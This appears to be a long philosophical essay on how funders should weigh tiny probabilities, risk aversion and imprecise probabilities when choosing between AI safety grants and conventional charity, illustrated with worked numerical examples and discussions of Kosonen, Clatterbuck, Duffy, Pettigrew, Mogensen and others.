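With a threshold of 10⁻⁵, the research grant has an expected value of zero because its chances of averting and of causing a catastrophe are both below the threshold. Both of the campaign's chances are above the threshold, so the campaign wins. Condorcet's threshold gives the same result. With Buffon's threshold of 10⁻⁴, the hospital wins.

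The strangest result comes from a threshold of 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, or 28 in a million. If we drop outcomes less likely than that, we ignore the campaign's 27 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe but count in full its 30 in a million chance of averting one. The campaign's value rises tenfold, although the campaign is no better. If the funder then revises the chance of harm from 27 to 29 in a million, the harm counts again and the value falls to a thirtieth of the inflated figure. Cutting the tails prevents this inflation because it removes the same amount of probability from the good end as from the bad. Stochastic discounting does not prevent it, because it also ignores a loss whose probability is just below the threshold.

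Something similar happens to the research grant at 2 × 10⁻⁶. Its chance of harm is rounded down to zero, and its value rises to roughly the campaign's. The grant comes out about 30,000 lives ahead only because rescaling the remaining probabilities slightly increases its chance of success.

Now suppose the funder applies the threshold to final outcomes. Survival has a probability of about 0.9 and catastrophe about 0.1, so none of these thresholds removes either outcome, and the campaign wins by its original margin. Cutting the tails of the final outcomes gives the same ranking. A grant that raised the chance of survival by only 10⁻³⁰ would also count in full, because survival is likely. This version therefore doesn't help a funder who adopted rounding down to avoid being swayed by tiny changes in probability.

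The choice of what to round matters as much as the threshold. Kosonen gives the example of a gamble that has a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise wins $10. With a threshold of 2%, someone who looks only at gains and losses ignores the possible loss and takes the gamble over a sure $1. Someone with $2,000 who looks at final wealth still counts the loss, because they are certain to end up with at least the $1,000 it would leave them, so they take the sure $1. Kosonen thinks that rounding gains and losses fits the motive for the theory better, but it must sometimes favour a stochastically dominated option. Rounding final outcomes can make the choice depend on how well things went in the distant past, as bounded utility can.

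### Splitting outcomes and ranking long shots

Any theory that drops outcomes individually needs a rule for what counts as one outcome. Pruss (2022) describes a lottery that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some enormous N. The lottery is obviously worth playing, but every prize is so unlikely that such a theory would drop all of them. The same happens to the campaign if its 30 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe is spread evenly over thirty years and we count each year separately. Each year's chance is then one in a million, so a threshold of 10⁻⁵ drops all of them.

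Kosonen considers treating outcomes as different only if we prefer one to the other. If we didn't care about the year, the thirty years would then count as one outcome again. But a future with 10¹⁶ lives and a future with one more life would count as different outcomes, and real futures could differ in countless such ways. Cutting the tails avoids this problem, because the total probability beyond a given point stays the same however finely we divide the outcomes.

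Clatterbuck raises a separate problem about options that all fall below the threshold. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and someone offers us one of two free missile launchers, with success rates of 1 in a billion and 1 in 2 billion. We should take the better one, but if both rates round to zero, we have no reason to prefer it. Letting ignored probabilities break ties gives the right answer here. It also ranks the campaign above the research grant at Buffon's threshold, while a certain benefit to one patient still beats both. But if the chance of stopping the asteroid is reason enough to choose one free launcher over another, it is unclear why, under this rule, it is no reason to pay a dollar for one.

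### Many small contributions

A large group of people can let a disaster happen because each of them treats a small probability as zero. In an example Clatterbuck takes from the philosopher Richard Chappell, a billion people could each make a moderate sacrifice to reduce the risk from an asteroid by 1 in a billion, but everyone ignores chances below 1 in 100 million. If each person's action is to fire a missile with an independent 1 in a billion chance of hitting the asteroid, together the missiles have a 63% chance of saving the world. Nobody fires, because each person treats their own missile's chance as zero and so sees no benefit in the sacrifice. Derek Parfit counted neglecting such chances among the mistakes of "moral mathematics", and thought it worst when the stakes are very high or people take the chance many times.

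Kosonen describes the same failure with harms instead of benefits. Someone celebrates by firing a gun into the air above a crowd. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's risk of being hit is small enough to ignore. The shot is therefore better for each person considered separately, even though the bullet will probably hit somebody.

One reply is to judge everyone's choices together and round down only if the group's combined chance of making a difference is also negligible. Under this rule, people would fire their missiles but wouldn't have to pay Pascal's mugger. A billion people who pay him have hardly a better chance of reward than one person does, because either he has magical powers or he doesn't. AI safety projects fall between these cases, since their successes are partly independent but a mistaken assumption could defeat many of them at once. *Summary*, a digest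 of Kosonen's work on the far future, gives what it calls a conservative estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety would cut the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. That figure is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's, so whether to round down still depends on the threshold and on how much spending we count as one choice.

Grouping can also distort the comparison of benefit and harm. If we ignore outcomes with a probability below a threshold of 10⁻⁵, one research grant is worth nothing. Four independent grants, approved together, have about a 12 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe and a 4 in a million chance of causing one. Only the benefit exceeds the threshold, so we value the package at 1.2 × 10¹¹ lives, 50% more than its true expected value.

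### Plans that fall apart

Small probabilities can become large as events unfold, so someone who rounds them down to zero may make a plan and later regret it. Suppose the campaign could cause a catastrophe only if there is a political backlash, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the backlash happens, continuing the campaign has a 2.7% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.1% chance of averting one. Stopping if the backlash happens avoids the harm and lowers the campaign's overall chance of averting a catastrophe only from 30 in a million to 29.

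A funder with a threshold of 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ ignores the harm at the start, so a plan to stop looks like a pure loss, and the funder would pay to make stopping impossible. Once the backlash arrives, the chance of catastrophe is 2.7%, which is far too large to ignore, and the same funder would strongly want to stop. This happens whether the funder drops outcomes or cuts tails.

Kosonen shows how to exploit someone who rounds small probabilities down to zero. With a threshold of 2%, they hold a gamble with a 99% chance of winning $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million. There is a 2% chance of an event that would turn the gamble into a 50% chance of each result. If it happens, they can give up the gamble and receive nothing. They know they would do this, but today they ignore the possible loss and notice only that giving up the gamble would lower their chance of winning the dollar from 99% to 98%.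 So they pay a small fee to remove the option, although they could have kept the gamble for free by declining the option when it came.

They could avoid the fee by resolving in advance never to swap, but they would then have to accept a 50% chance of losing a million dollars when they could walk away without losing anything. Kosonen considers this untenable, and the conclusion would be the same however large the loss. Both the exploitation and the bad plan come from violating Independence, which Wilkinson's extension of expected value also violates.

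### Evidence too coarse to use

Clatterbuck thinks the objections are strongest when we know the small probability exactly, as with a fair coin. In most real decisions, the probability expresses our uncertainty about how the world works, and our evidence limits how precisely we can estimate it. A forecaster may be able to tell a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. Clatterbuck argues that if our evidence doesn't let us distinguish two probabilities, we may treat them as equal when making a decision. We may therefore round a tiny probability down to zero if we can't distinguish it from zero.

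In Monton's example, Pascal's mugger offers you a billion dollars for your wallet, which contains one dollar, but if you refuse, another stranger might offer two billion. Suppose you think the first mugger has a one in a billion chance of telling the truth. You should then keep your wallet if the second offer has more than a one in two billion chance of paying out, and hand it over otherwise. Nobody has evidence precise enough to tell which side of that threshold the chance falls on.

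The evidence sets the threshold on this account, so the threshold is less arbitrary than Buffon's or Monton's. The rules of rational choice also stay the same below the threshold, although our ability to apply them changes. But the account may permit too much. Most of us give some credence to theories on which a particular event is impossible, so zero will often be within the range our evidence allows. Clatterbuck acknowledges that rounding down might then always be permissible.

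She also admits that rounding down looks reckless in a version of the asteroid case where a missile's chance of success is somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million. She favours leaning towards the higher figure there, because wasting money on a missile is a much smaller mistake than failing to stop the asteroid. Rounding down becomes more reasonable when building the missile could also be a serious mistake, for instance if terrorists might steal it and use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth.

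AI safety grants resemble that two-sided case. The defence applies to the campaign because no funder has evidence precise enough to distinguish a 30 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe from a 27 in a million chance of causing one. If we treat the two chances as equal, the campaign is worth nothing and the hospital grant beats it. The same reasoning would apply to chances of 30% and 27% if the evidence were as coarse, so the defence doesn't depend on the chances being small.

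The research grant may survive rounding, depending on the kind of error in the funder's estimates. If the funder could measure each chance only to within several in a million, the grant's chances of 3 in a million and 1 in a million would be indistinguishable from each other and from zero. But funders arrive at such figures by multiplying larger quantities, such as the risk of catastrophe and the share of it a project might remove, so the errors tend to scale with the estimates. If each figure could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the campaign's two chances would overlap but the research grant's would not, and the grant would rank first. Clatterbuck warns against counting the chance that a technology averts an AI apocalypse while ignoring the chance that it hastens one. Dropping outcomes less likely than 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ has this effect on the campaign.

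### Is AI safety a Pascal's mugging?

In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) argues that an action is a Pascal's mugging when it has only a tiny chance of changing the outcome. A high chance of AI catastrophe, or "p(doom)", doesn't show that your own action is any more likely to change the outcome. Thornley rejects both the dismissal of AI safety work as a Pascal's mugging, which critics sometimes make, and the defence, which is often given, that a high p(doom) keeps it from being one.

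Thornley supports this with a story. At the end of time, God will toss a coin. Everyone goes to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley says he can make it land heads in return for your wallet. You give him a "1 in a bajillion" chance of telling the truth, and he reminds you that the fates of ten bajillion people are at stake. It would be absurd for him to add that this can't be a mugging because the probability of hell is 50%. Thornley nevertheless thinks that one person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough to avoid this problem, since most readers are within about four introductions of a president or the head of an AI company.

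This gives no figure to compare with a threshold. A 3 in a million chance is far higher than the stranger's, but it is still below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. The level of risk also matters more than the story suggests. If the research grant averts a fixed share of catastrophes, its chance of averting one rises from 3 in a million to 15 in a million when the risk rises from 10% to 50%. That puts the grant above a threshold of 10 in a million. In the story, the stranger's power over the coin is so doubtful that no change in the odds of hell could make a similar difference.

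One commenter on the post said that people usually cite the high risk when discussing what society should do. A government or a whole society can plausibly reduce a large risk by a lot, so the reply succeeds for them. Another commenter made the point behind Chappell's asteroid example, that many tiny contributions can add up to a large reduction even if no single contributor is likely to make the difference. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked the same question about cancer research in a reply headed *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* A different commenter objected that the stranger can only help or do nothing, whereas people who work on AI safety have a small chance of causing the catastrophe they hope to prevent. Someone responded that anyone entering the field should consider both chances.

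Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, offers a way to dismiss the mugger without setting a general threshold for small probabilities. He compares a man who promises to save a quadrillion people by magic with a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Both rewards are extremely unlikely, but only the magic would require us to abandon our understanding of the world. Kaczmarek proposes that we may ignore possibilities that occur only in theories we scarcely believe, but must take unlikely events like the snow seriously.

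Many AI researchers give an AI catastrophe a chance of 10% or more, so neither a catastrophe nor a grant that helps to prevent one is outlandish in this sense. Endless settlement of space might be outlandish. A funder who gives Wilkinson's settlement model a probability of one in a million, and finds its physics far-fetched, could ignore the model, which would stop it from making every expected value undefined. The funder would still count the research grant's 3 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe and its 1 in a million chance of causing one.

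## Risk aversion about doing harm

A funder who considers both the chance that the research grant averts a catastrophe and the chance that it causes one may still give more weight to the chance of causing one. The two outcomes change the world by the same amount, but many people would be more ashamed of causing a catastrophe than proud of averting one.

Someone is *risk averse* about a quantity if they would rather have its average for certain than gamble on it. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two things donors may mean when they call themselves risk averse. They may fear a bad world, whoever brings it about (*axiological* risk aversion), or they may fear that their own gift will achieve nothing or do harm (*difference-making* risk aversion).

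As long as survival is good, risk aversion about outcomes gives a funder no reason to avoid the campaign, because the campaign raises the overall chance of survival more than the research grant does. But a funder who is risk averse about doing harm will also consider that the campaign is 27 times as likely as the grant to cause a catastrophe.

### Counting harm more heavily

Suppose harm counts w times as much as an equal amount of good. A grant with probability p of averting a catastrophe and probability q of causing one is then worth

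V(p − wq)

With w at 1, this is the ordinary expected value. The hospital grant is worth 1,000 lives throughout.

| Weight on harm (w) | Research | Campaign | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | Campaign |
| 1.05 | 1.95 × 10¹⁰ | 1.65 × 10¹⁰ | Research |
| 1.5 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | −1.05 × 10¹¹ | Research |
| 4 | −10¹⁰ | −7.8 × 10¹¹ | Hospital |

The research grant becomes the better choice once w passes about 1.04, so a funder who weighs harm only 4% more than help would prefer it to the campaign. The campaign is worse than doing nothing when w is above 1.11, and the research grant is worse than doing nothing when w is above 3. Each limit equals the odds that the grant helps rather than harms, which are 30 to 27 for the campaign and 3 to 1 for the research grant. At the 60/40 odds that Karnofsky found reasonable for the next few decades, a project would be worthwhile until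 w reached 1.5. At 51/49 odds, the limit is 1.04.

The limits are lower if survival might turn out badly, because helping humanity survive into a terrible future also does harm. If one surviving future in five is as bad as the others are good, the campaign's value falls below zero at a w of about 1.07 and the research grant's at about 1.86.

### Four models

Laura Duffy built four models of risk aversion for a 2023 report, Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* One of them applies Buchak's risk-weighted theory to the state of the world. We start with the worst outcome and add each step up from it, multiplied by a function r of the chance of getting at least that far:

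REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Here u₁ to uₙ are the utilities of the outcomes from worst to best, and Pₖ is the chance of outcome k or better. If r(P) = P, the result is expected utility. If r(P) = P², a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%, so the worst outcomes matter more.

If we use that squared function and set utility equal to value, the campaign adds 5.4 × 10¹⁰ to the risk-weighted total and the research grant adds 3.6 × 10¹⁰. Both figures are nearly twice the ordinary expected values, while the hospital grant still adds 1,000. Aversion to a bad world therefore strengthens the case for AI safety work when survival is sure to be good.

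Duffy and Clatterbuck also developed a difference-making version, which puts the change a grant makes in place of the final outcome. The worst result of an AI grant is then −V, the likeliest is 0 and the best is +V, and the formula becomes

V[r(p) − (1 − r(1 − q))]

Squaring now shrinks the research grant's 3 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe to 9 in a trillion, while its 1 in a million chance of causing one counts as 2 in a million. The grant comes out at −2 × 10¹⁰ and the campaign at −5.4 × 10¹¹. Much gentler functions also make both options worse than doing nothing. If r(P) = Pᵏ, this happens once k passes about 1.01 for the campaign and about 1.08 for the research grant.

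The research grant does badly here because it might cause harm. Without that risk, it would still be worth 90,000 lives under the squared function, ninety times as much as the hospital grant, even though it would almost certainly achieve nothing.

Duffy's third model, *weighted linear utility*, comes from work by Bottomley and Williamson. The weight on an outcome depends on how good or bad it is, instead of on its place in the ranking:

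WLU = (p₁w₁v₁ + … + pₙwₙvₙ) / (p₁w₁ + … + pₙwₙ)

Better outcomes get lower weights. If harm has weight w and everything else has weight 1, the denominator is almost 1 for our grants, and we are back to the calculation in the table. In Duffy's model the weight grows with the size of the harm, so a project that might kill a billion people scores lower than one with the same odds that might kill ten. In the rank-based version, multiplying all the stakes by the same factor never turns a good project into a bad one.

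Both of these difference-making models reward a grant only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. One could object that lowering the probability of a catastrophe is already an achievement. Duffy's last model accepts this, and directs the aversion at our ignorance of how far a grant raises or lowers the risk. We calculate the expected difference under many sets of assumptions, then give extra weight to the worst answers. This is a form of *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of gambles with unknown odds. Greaves and colleagues illustrate ambiguity aversion with a simple formula that uses only the extremes:

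(1 − α) × highest answer + α × lowest answer

If the campaign's chance of causing a catastrophe could again be anywhere from 20 to 35 in a million, the campaign is worse than doing nothing when α is above two-thirds. If the research grant's chance of harm is uncertain in the same proportion, the grant has a positive value at any α and is better than the campaign when α is above about 0.54. A funder who knew the probabilities exactly would choose the campaign, because there would be no uncertainty about them to be averse to.

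### Duffy's results

Duffy compared two types of existential risk project, *risky* and *conservative*, with health and animal charities. The risky type has a higher expected value than the conservative type, but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. For each type, Duffy tried effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years and effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years (both are 90% ranges).

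The table gives some of the results as powers of ten per $1,000 spent. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good, roughly years of healthy life, and −3 means at least 1,000 units of harm. The units differ between models, so the scores are best compared within a column.

| Project | Expected value | Averse to a bad world | Averse to failing or doing harm | Expected difference, mild ambiguity aversion | Expected difference, stronger ambiguity aversion |
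|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, long-lasting | 5 | 4 | −5 | 3 | −5 |
| Conservative, long-lasting | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 | 4 |
| Risky, shorter | 3 | 2 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| Conservative, shorter | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle column uses the rank-based difference-making model with moderate aversion. Duffy explains the levels of aversion with a choice between saving 10 people for certain and a gamble on saving 1,000. A risk-neutral donor takes the gamble if it has more than a 1% chance of success, while the donor in this column requires at least 5%. Even a donor who requires only 3% would reject every existential risk project in the report. In the power function above, a 3% threshold corresponds to a k of about 1.3, well above the 1.08 at which the research grant fails.

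Even slight risk aversion about doing harm put the risky projects below doing nothing, while the conservative ones still ranked above it at low levels of aversion. When Duffy credited projects for changing the probability of catastrophe, the conservative ones did well at both levels of ambiguity aversion. The penalty for uncertainty also applies outside existential risk. A road safety law campaign with a 24% chance of success matched malaria nets on expected value, but low to moderate aversion to having no impact cut its relative cost-effectiveness by at least half.

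Rethink Priorities (2023) published the inputs for twelve hypothetical $100 million projects in a follow-up that counts only the next 120 to 180 years. Two of the projects have the same 90% chance of changing existential risk and offer the same reduction if they succeed, but the probability that the change is good is 90% for one and 55% for the other. This difference lowers the expected value from 188 to 88 years of healthy life per $1,000. Under the rank-based model with the 3% attitude, it lowers the score from about 2 to about −16.

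The research grant's equivalent figure is 75%, between those two. But Duffy assumed that a backfire in these two scenarios would do at most 60% as much harm as a success would do good, whereas the harm from the campaign causing a catastrophe equals the benefit of averting one. Duffy's models would therefore penalize the campaign more than either project.

Puzzlingly, a third project also scores about −16, even though it has the same 90% chances and offers a larger reduction in risk. Under the rank-based formula, raising the chances of averting and causing a catastrophe by the same factor should not turn a good project into a bad one, so this score may be an artifact of simulating very rare events. Both reports date from 2023. Rethink Priorities last revised the follow-up that November and has since built tools that let donors choose their own risk attitude. Many of the reports' inputs are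 guesses, so the exact scores are not very reliable, but the main pattern doesn't depend on the simulation because it follows from the odds of helping and harming.

### Worse results for everyone

A funder with w between 1.04 and 3 picks the research grant over the campaign, even though the campaign gives humanity a better chance of surviving. Greaves and colleagues think a preference like this can't be pure benevolence, which they define as wanting the world to be better.

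They show the conflict with a coin toss. If you do nothing, the world is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A adds 10 either way. Option B adds nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails, where x is a small bonus. The world ends up at 20 or 10 under A, and at 10 or 20 + x under B, so B stochastically dominates. But A makes a certain difference and B might make none. Someone who values each difference at its square root prefers A unless x exceeds 20. (The paper puts the limit at 2.5, which is too low.)

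Groups of risk-averse people can do even worse. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but also does a little damage, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both choose the risky project, they save four lives for certain. But each dislikes the chance of saving nobody, so both choose the safe project, and together they save four lives and do the damage twice.

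Aversion to harm can have the same result. Suppose a bill has an even chance of passing. One funder's project will save three lives if it passes and cause two deaths if it fails, while another funder's project will cause two deaths if it passes and save three lives if it fails. Together the projects are certain to save one life on net. But if harms are given twice the weight of benefits (w = 2), each project has a negative expected value on its own, so neither goes ahead.

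At least some versions of ambiguity aversion avoid the conflict with dominance, but ambiguity aversion still faces the group problem. Suppose two people bet on opposite colours, and each can draw from an urn with known proportions or from one with unknown proportions and a slightly larger prize. If both use the same urn, exactly one is sure to win, so choosing the unknown urn would guarantee the pair the larger prize. Ambiguity aversion may still lead both to choose the known urn.

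One reply is that Rio and Renzo should care about the difference they make together. Greaves and colleagues agree that this would solve the pair's problem, but ask why the group should stop at two. If it grows to include everyone, little is left of the concern with one's own contribution. Clatterbuck is more sympathetic to a middle position, in which a moral community wants its shared efforts to achieve something. Applied to the AI safety field, this would leave room for risky grants, since many independent projects together are much more likely to do good overall than any one of them alone.

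Clatterbuck also suggests that focusing on differences may be a useful shortcut, because we usually know more about what an act changes than about the world's total value. This is reasonable if the funder checks for dominated options. In the three-grant example, however, that check means comparing the chances of survival, and the campaign is again the best option.

Her other defence is that actually causing good or harm may matter morally. We blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who gets home by luck, even if both took the same risk. Wanting to make a difference isn't only vanity either, since people also object when someone else spends millions on a cause that will almost certainly achieve nothing. Greaves and colleagues suspect that donors often want their own lives to be meaningful, and doubt that a life gains meaning from an imitation of benevolence. But they allow that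 morality may include more than benevolence, so a funder who thinks it wrong to gamble with other people's survival can accept their whole argument and still give harm extra weight.

### Doing nothing as the safe option

A more practical problem for such a funder is that almost everything we do might cause a disaster somewhere. *Better difference-making views* uses the example of tornadoes that start from tiny disturbances in the air. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a tornado whether or not you act, but acting changes the conditions under which it strikes. Acting is then as likely to prevent a tornado as to cause one. The prospects for the world are the same either way, yet any w above 1 counts against acting.

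The hospital grant has the same problem once we allow for side effects. If saving a thousand people has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe and the same chance of averting one, a funder with w = 2 values the grant at about minus ten million lives. The research grant, with the same two chances added, is still worth about ten billion lives. A funder who is averse to doing harm and accounts for side effects may therefore prefer AI safety research to hospitals.

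The answer also depends on what counts as doing nothing. At w = 2, starting the campaign is worth −2.4 × 10¹¹. But if the campaign is already under way and continuing is the default, stopping it has a 30 in a million chance of allowing a catastrophe and a 27 in a million chance of preventing one, so stopping is worth −3.3 × 10¹¹. The funder should therefore not start the campaign, but should not stop it once it is under way. Someone could reply that withdrawing help differs morally from causing harm, but they would then have to explain that distinction as well as choose a value for w.

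### When aversion to bad worlds counts against survival

Caring only about the final state of the world avoids these puzzles. In *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, Lara Buchak examines how attitudes to risk affect the choice between a proven health programme and one that reduces a small chance of nuclear annihilation. In her example, where survival is always good, aversion to a bad world favours reducing the nuclear risk. Richard Pettigrew argued in 2022 that the same aversion can make preventing extinction a mistake if survival might be terrible.

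Pettigrew's model gives a long happy future a value of 10¹⁹ and a probability of one in 100,000. A long miserable future is as bad as the happy one is good, and a hundred times less likely. Extinction within a century has a probability of 1%, and otherwise the future is mediocre, with a value of 10¹¹. On expected value, preventing extinction is clearly good. Pettigrew then applies Buchak's formula with r(P) = P¹·⁵. Someone with this attitude to risk would accept about 35 for certain in place of an even chance of 100 or nothing. Under this formula, a small increase in the chance of the miserable future matters about 316 times as much as an equal increase in the chance of the happy one. That outweighs the happy future being a hundred times as likely, so extinction ranks above survival.

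Pettigrew doesn't recommend acting on this. Mogensen (2022) explains in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Pettigrew takes it to cast doubt on setting priorities by combining a theory of value with a decision rule and accepting whatever follows. Some readers instead blame the risk-weighted rule, since few people would end the world to avoid a one in ten million chance of misery. Pettigrew replies that expected utility has implications for the distant future that are just as hard to accept.

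The result depends heavily on how rare the extreme futures are. Pettigrew grants that it is sensitive to the probability of the miserable future, but says that a more risk-averse person would reach the same verdict at lower probabilities. This reply works only up to a point. With his other numbers fixed, k must exceed about 1.4 if the miserable future has a probability of one in ten million. If the probability is one in a billion, k must exceed about 229, because the mediocre futures are then enough to make survival worthwhile.

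In the three-grant example, good futures are common, so r shrinks their weight much less. If 60% of surviving futures are good and 40% are equally bad, the AI grants do harm only when k is above about 3.4. If 80% are good, the threshold is nearly 12. Buchak considers it close to the limit of what is reasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half, which corresponds to a k of about 2.6. A funder that risk-averse would still rank the campaign first in both cases.

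Pettigrew has a further argument for people who aren't risk averse themselves. He describes a climber leading a roped party who must decide, without asking the others, whether to risk a dangerous stretch. He thinks the leader should turn back even if most of the party would go on, because some would not. Our choices about extinction likewise affect huge numbers of people, many of them probably cautious, so he concludes that we should choose cautiously on their behalf. Buchak defends a similar principle for decisions that mainly affect future generations.

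Mogensen replies that respect for people's attitudes to risk doesn't support Pettigrew's calculation, which adds up everyone's welfare before allowing for risk. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other nothing. The total is certain to rise from 10 to 11, so a rule that adds first favours the toss, however cautious the rule is. But if each person squares the probability of winning when valuing the toss, it is worth only 2.75 to each of them, and both would refuse it. Respecting their attitudes means working out what the gamble is worth to each person before adding.

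A person-by-person approach is hard to apply to extinction because who exists depends on what happens, and someone who never exists has no level of welfare to put into the formula. Mogensen examines a fix that evaluates each possible population separately and then combines the results, but it can rank a prospect lower merely because the prospect adds a person with a good life.

These objections don't affect a funder who is personally averse to bad worlds and gives terrible futures a substantial probability. That funder has a reason to look for projects that improve the future if humanity survives, as well as projects that make survival more likely. In Pettigrew's model, with k at 1.5, preventing extinction becomes the better choice again if the same work also shifts a little probability from miserable futures to happy ones. More cautious funders need a larger shift.

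## When the probabilities themselves are indeterminate

A funder who has settled on an attitude to risk still needs probabilities, and the evidence may not determine them. If the funder picks figures anyway, the ranking of the grants depends on an arbitrary choice.

With *imprecise probabilities*, the funder instead keeps every assignment that is reasonable given the evidence, and needs a rule for choosing when their expected values disagree. Under the *maximality rule*, one option is better than another only if all the assignments agree:

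A is better than B if and only if EV(A) > EV(B) on every assignment in the set

Under the maximality rule, the funder may choose any option that no other available option beats in this way. Clatterbuck's defence of rounding also starts from evidence too coarse to distinguish two probabilities. But she treats them as equal, whereas the maximality rule leaves open which is larger.

### What a range does to the three grants

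V is again 10¹⁶, and the chances of averting a catastrophe are still 30 in a million for the campaign and 3 in a million for the research grant. But the chances of causing one are now imprecise.

| Grant | Chance of causing (per million) | Net change (per million) | Expected value (lives) | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | Better |
| Research | 0.5 to 2 | +2.5 to +1 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ | Better |
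| Campaign | 20 to 40 | +10 to −10 | 10¹¹ to −10¹¹ | Cannot be ranked |

The research grant beats the hospital grant under every probability assignment. If the two ranges vary independently, the campaign cannot be ranked against either grant. The funder may therefore choose research or the campaign, but not the hospital, even though the hospital grant does not rank below the campaign.

The campaign and doing nothing are not tied. If they were, saving a thousand patients as well would make the campaign better. But the two still could not be ranked, because a thousand lives cannot make up for a possible loss of 10¹¹. Options can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges overlap. A second campaign with the same unknown chance of harm but a 31 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe would have a net change of between +11 and −9, and it would be better than the first on every probability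 assignment.

The range has more than one midpoint, and choosing between them is as arbitrary as choosing a single probability. The arithmetic mean of 20 and 40 is 30, which makes the campaign worth nothing. A funder who thinks in ratios would use the geometric mean, about 28.3, which makes the campaign worth 1.7 × 10¹⁰ lives.

*A note against the maximality rule* uses the example of someone who puts the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk at between 0.45 and 0.65. If helping and harming matter equally, three-quarters of that range favours the pause, yet the maximality rule favours neither option. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* suggests that options can be more or less justified even where the probability assignments disagree. A commenter on it doubts that the set of assignments contains meaningful information beyond what its members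 agree on. Measuring shares of a range also raises the problem of scale again, since half of the range from 20 to 40 lies below 30 on a linear scale, but about 58% does on a logarithmic one.

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) describes a more serious objection, from Adam Elga. Suppose the probability of some event could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. One bet pays $15 if the event does not happen and loses $10 if it does, and a second bet reverses the payoffs. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But each bet alone is expected to lose money at some probabilities in that range, so the maximality rule allows someone who considers them one at a time to turn down both. Elga concludes that rational people have precise probabilities. Mogensen grants that this is a drawback of maximality, but finds that rival rules have problems at least as bad. For instance, judging each option by its worst probability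 assignment gets the bets right but demands extreme pessimism.

### From ordinary ignorance to cluelessness

The ranges in the table are fairly narrow. Some philosophers think that ranges reflecting our actual uncertainty would include both benefit and harm for nearly any altruistic project.

Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) starts with someone stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and, before long, which children people conceive. Those children's actions will matter far more than the old lady's crossing. The effects of those actions will not actually cancel out, since the sum of many independent effects tends to grow in size with their number. They do cancel out in expectation, because for every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible one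 in which not helping her does. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and thinks it harmless.

*Complex cluelessness* arises when we have some reasons to think that the unforeseen effects of one option will tend to be much better, different reasons to think the same of the other option, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Saving children changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they balance. The campaign grant presents the same problem, because the case for expecting a political backlash has nothing in common with the case for expecting good laws.

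Mogensen compares the bed nets, which save a young child's life for about $4,500, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children for about $7,500 each. But a larger population might invent more or use up more resources, and either could slightly change the risk of human extinction. With enough future lives at stake, a change of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could outweigh the direct benefits of both charities. Mogensen concludes that someone who cares only about the overall good, has suitably imprecise beliefs and follows the maximality rule need not prefer the nets.

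He expects the same of work on AI risks, because nobody can observe whether such work achieves its ultimate aim. He admits that he cannot prove that beliefs must be so spread out and that he relies largely on intuition for this step. He is inclined to think the usual charitable priorities are right, but he knows of no decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain we are.

### The unawareness argument

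Greaves and Mogensen mostly discuss effects that people have thought of. In a 2025 series of forum posts, Anthony DiGiovanni extended the argument to effects that nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also titled *Cluelessness*, sets it out in three premises:

- *The normative premise.* To prefer A to B for the sake of the overall good, we need reason to expect that an idealized version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value. It is not enough that A looks good by some rule of thumb.
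- *The conceptual premise.* If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no reason to expect that verdict to go one way or the other. Having a best guess does not change this.
- *The empirical premise.* Our understanding of the consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other for the sake of the overall good.

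Our understanding is coarse partly because the outcomes we can name are so broad. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers a vast number of futures, some much worse than others. There are also outcomes nobody has imagined, and those we have imagined may be a biased sample, since we tend to notice possibilities that interest us. DiGiovanni adds that people trying to improve the long-run future have repeatedly discovered considerations that made a seemingly good project look bad, so they will probably discover more.

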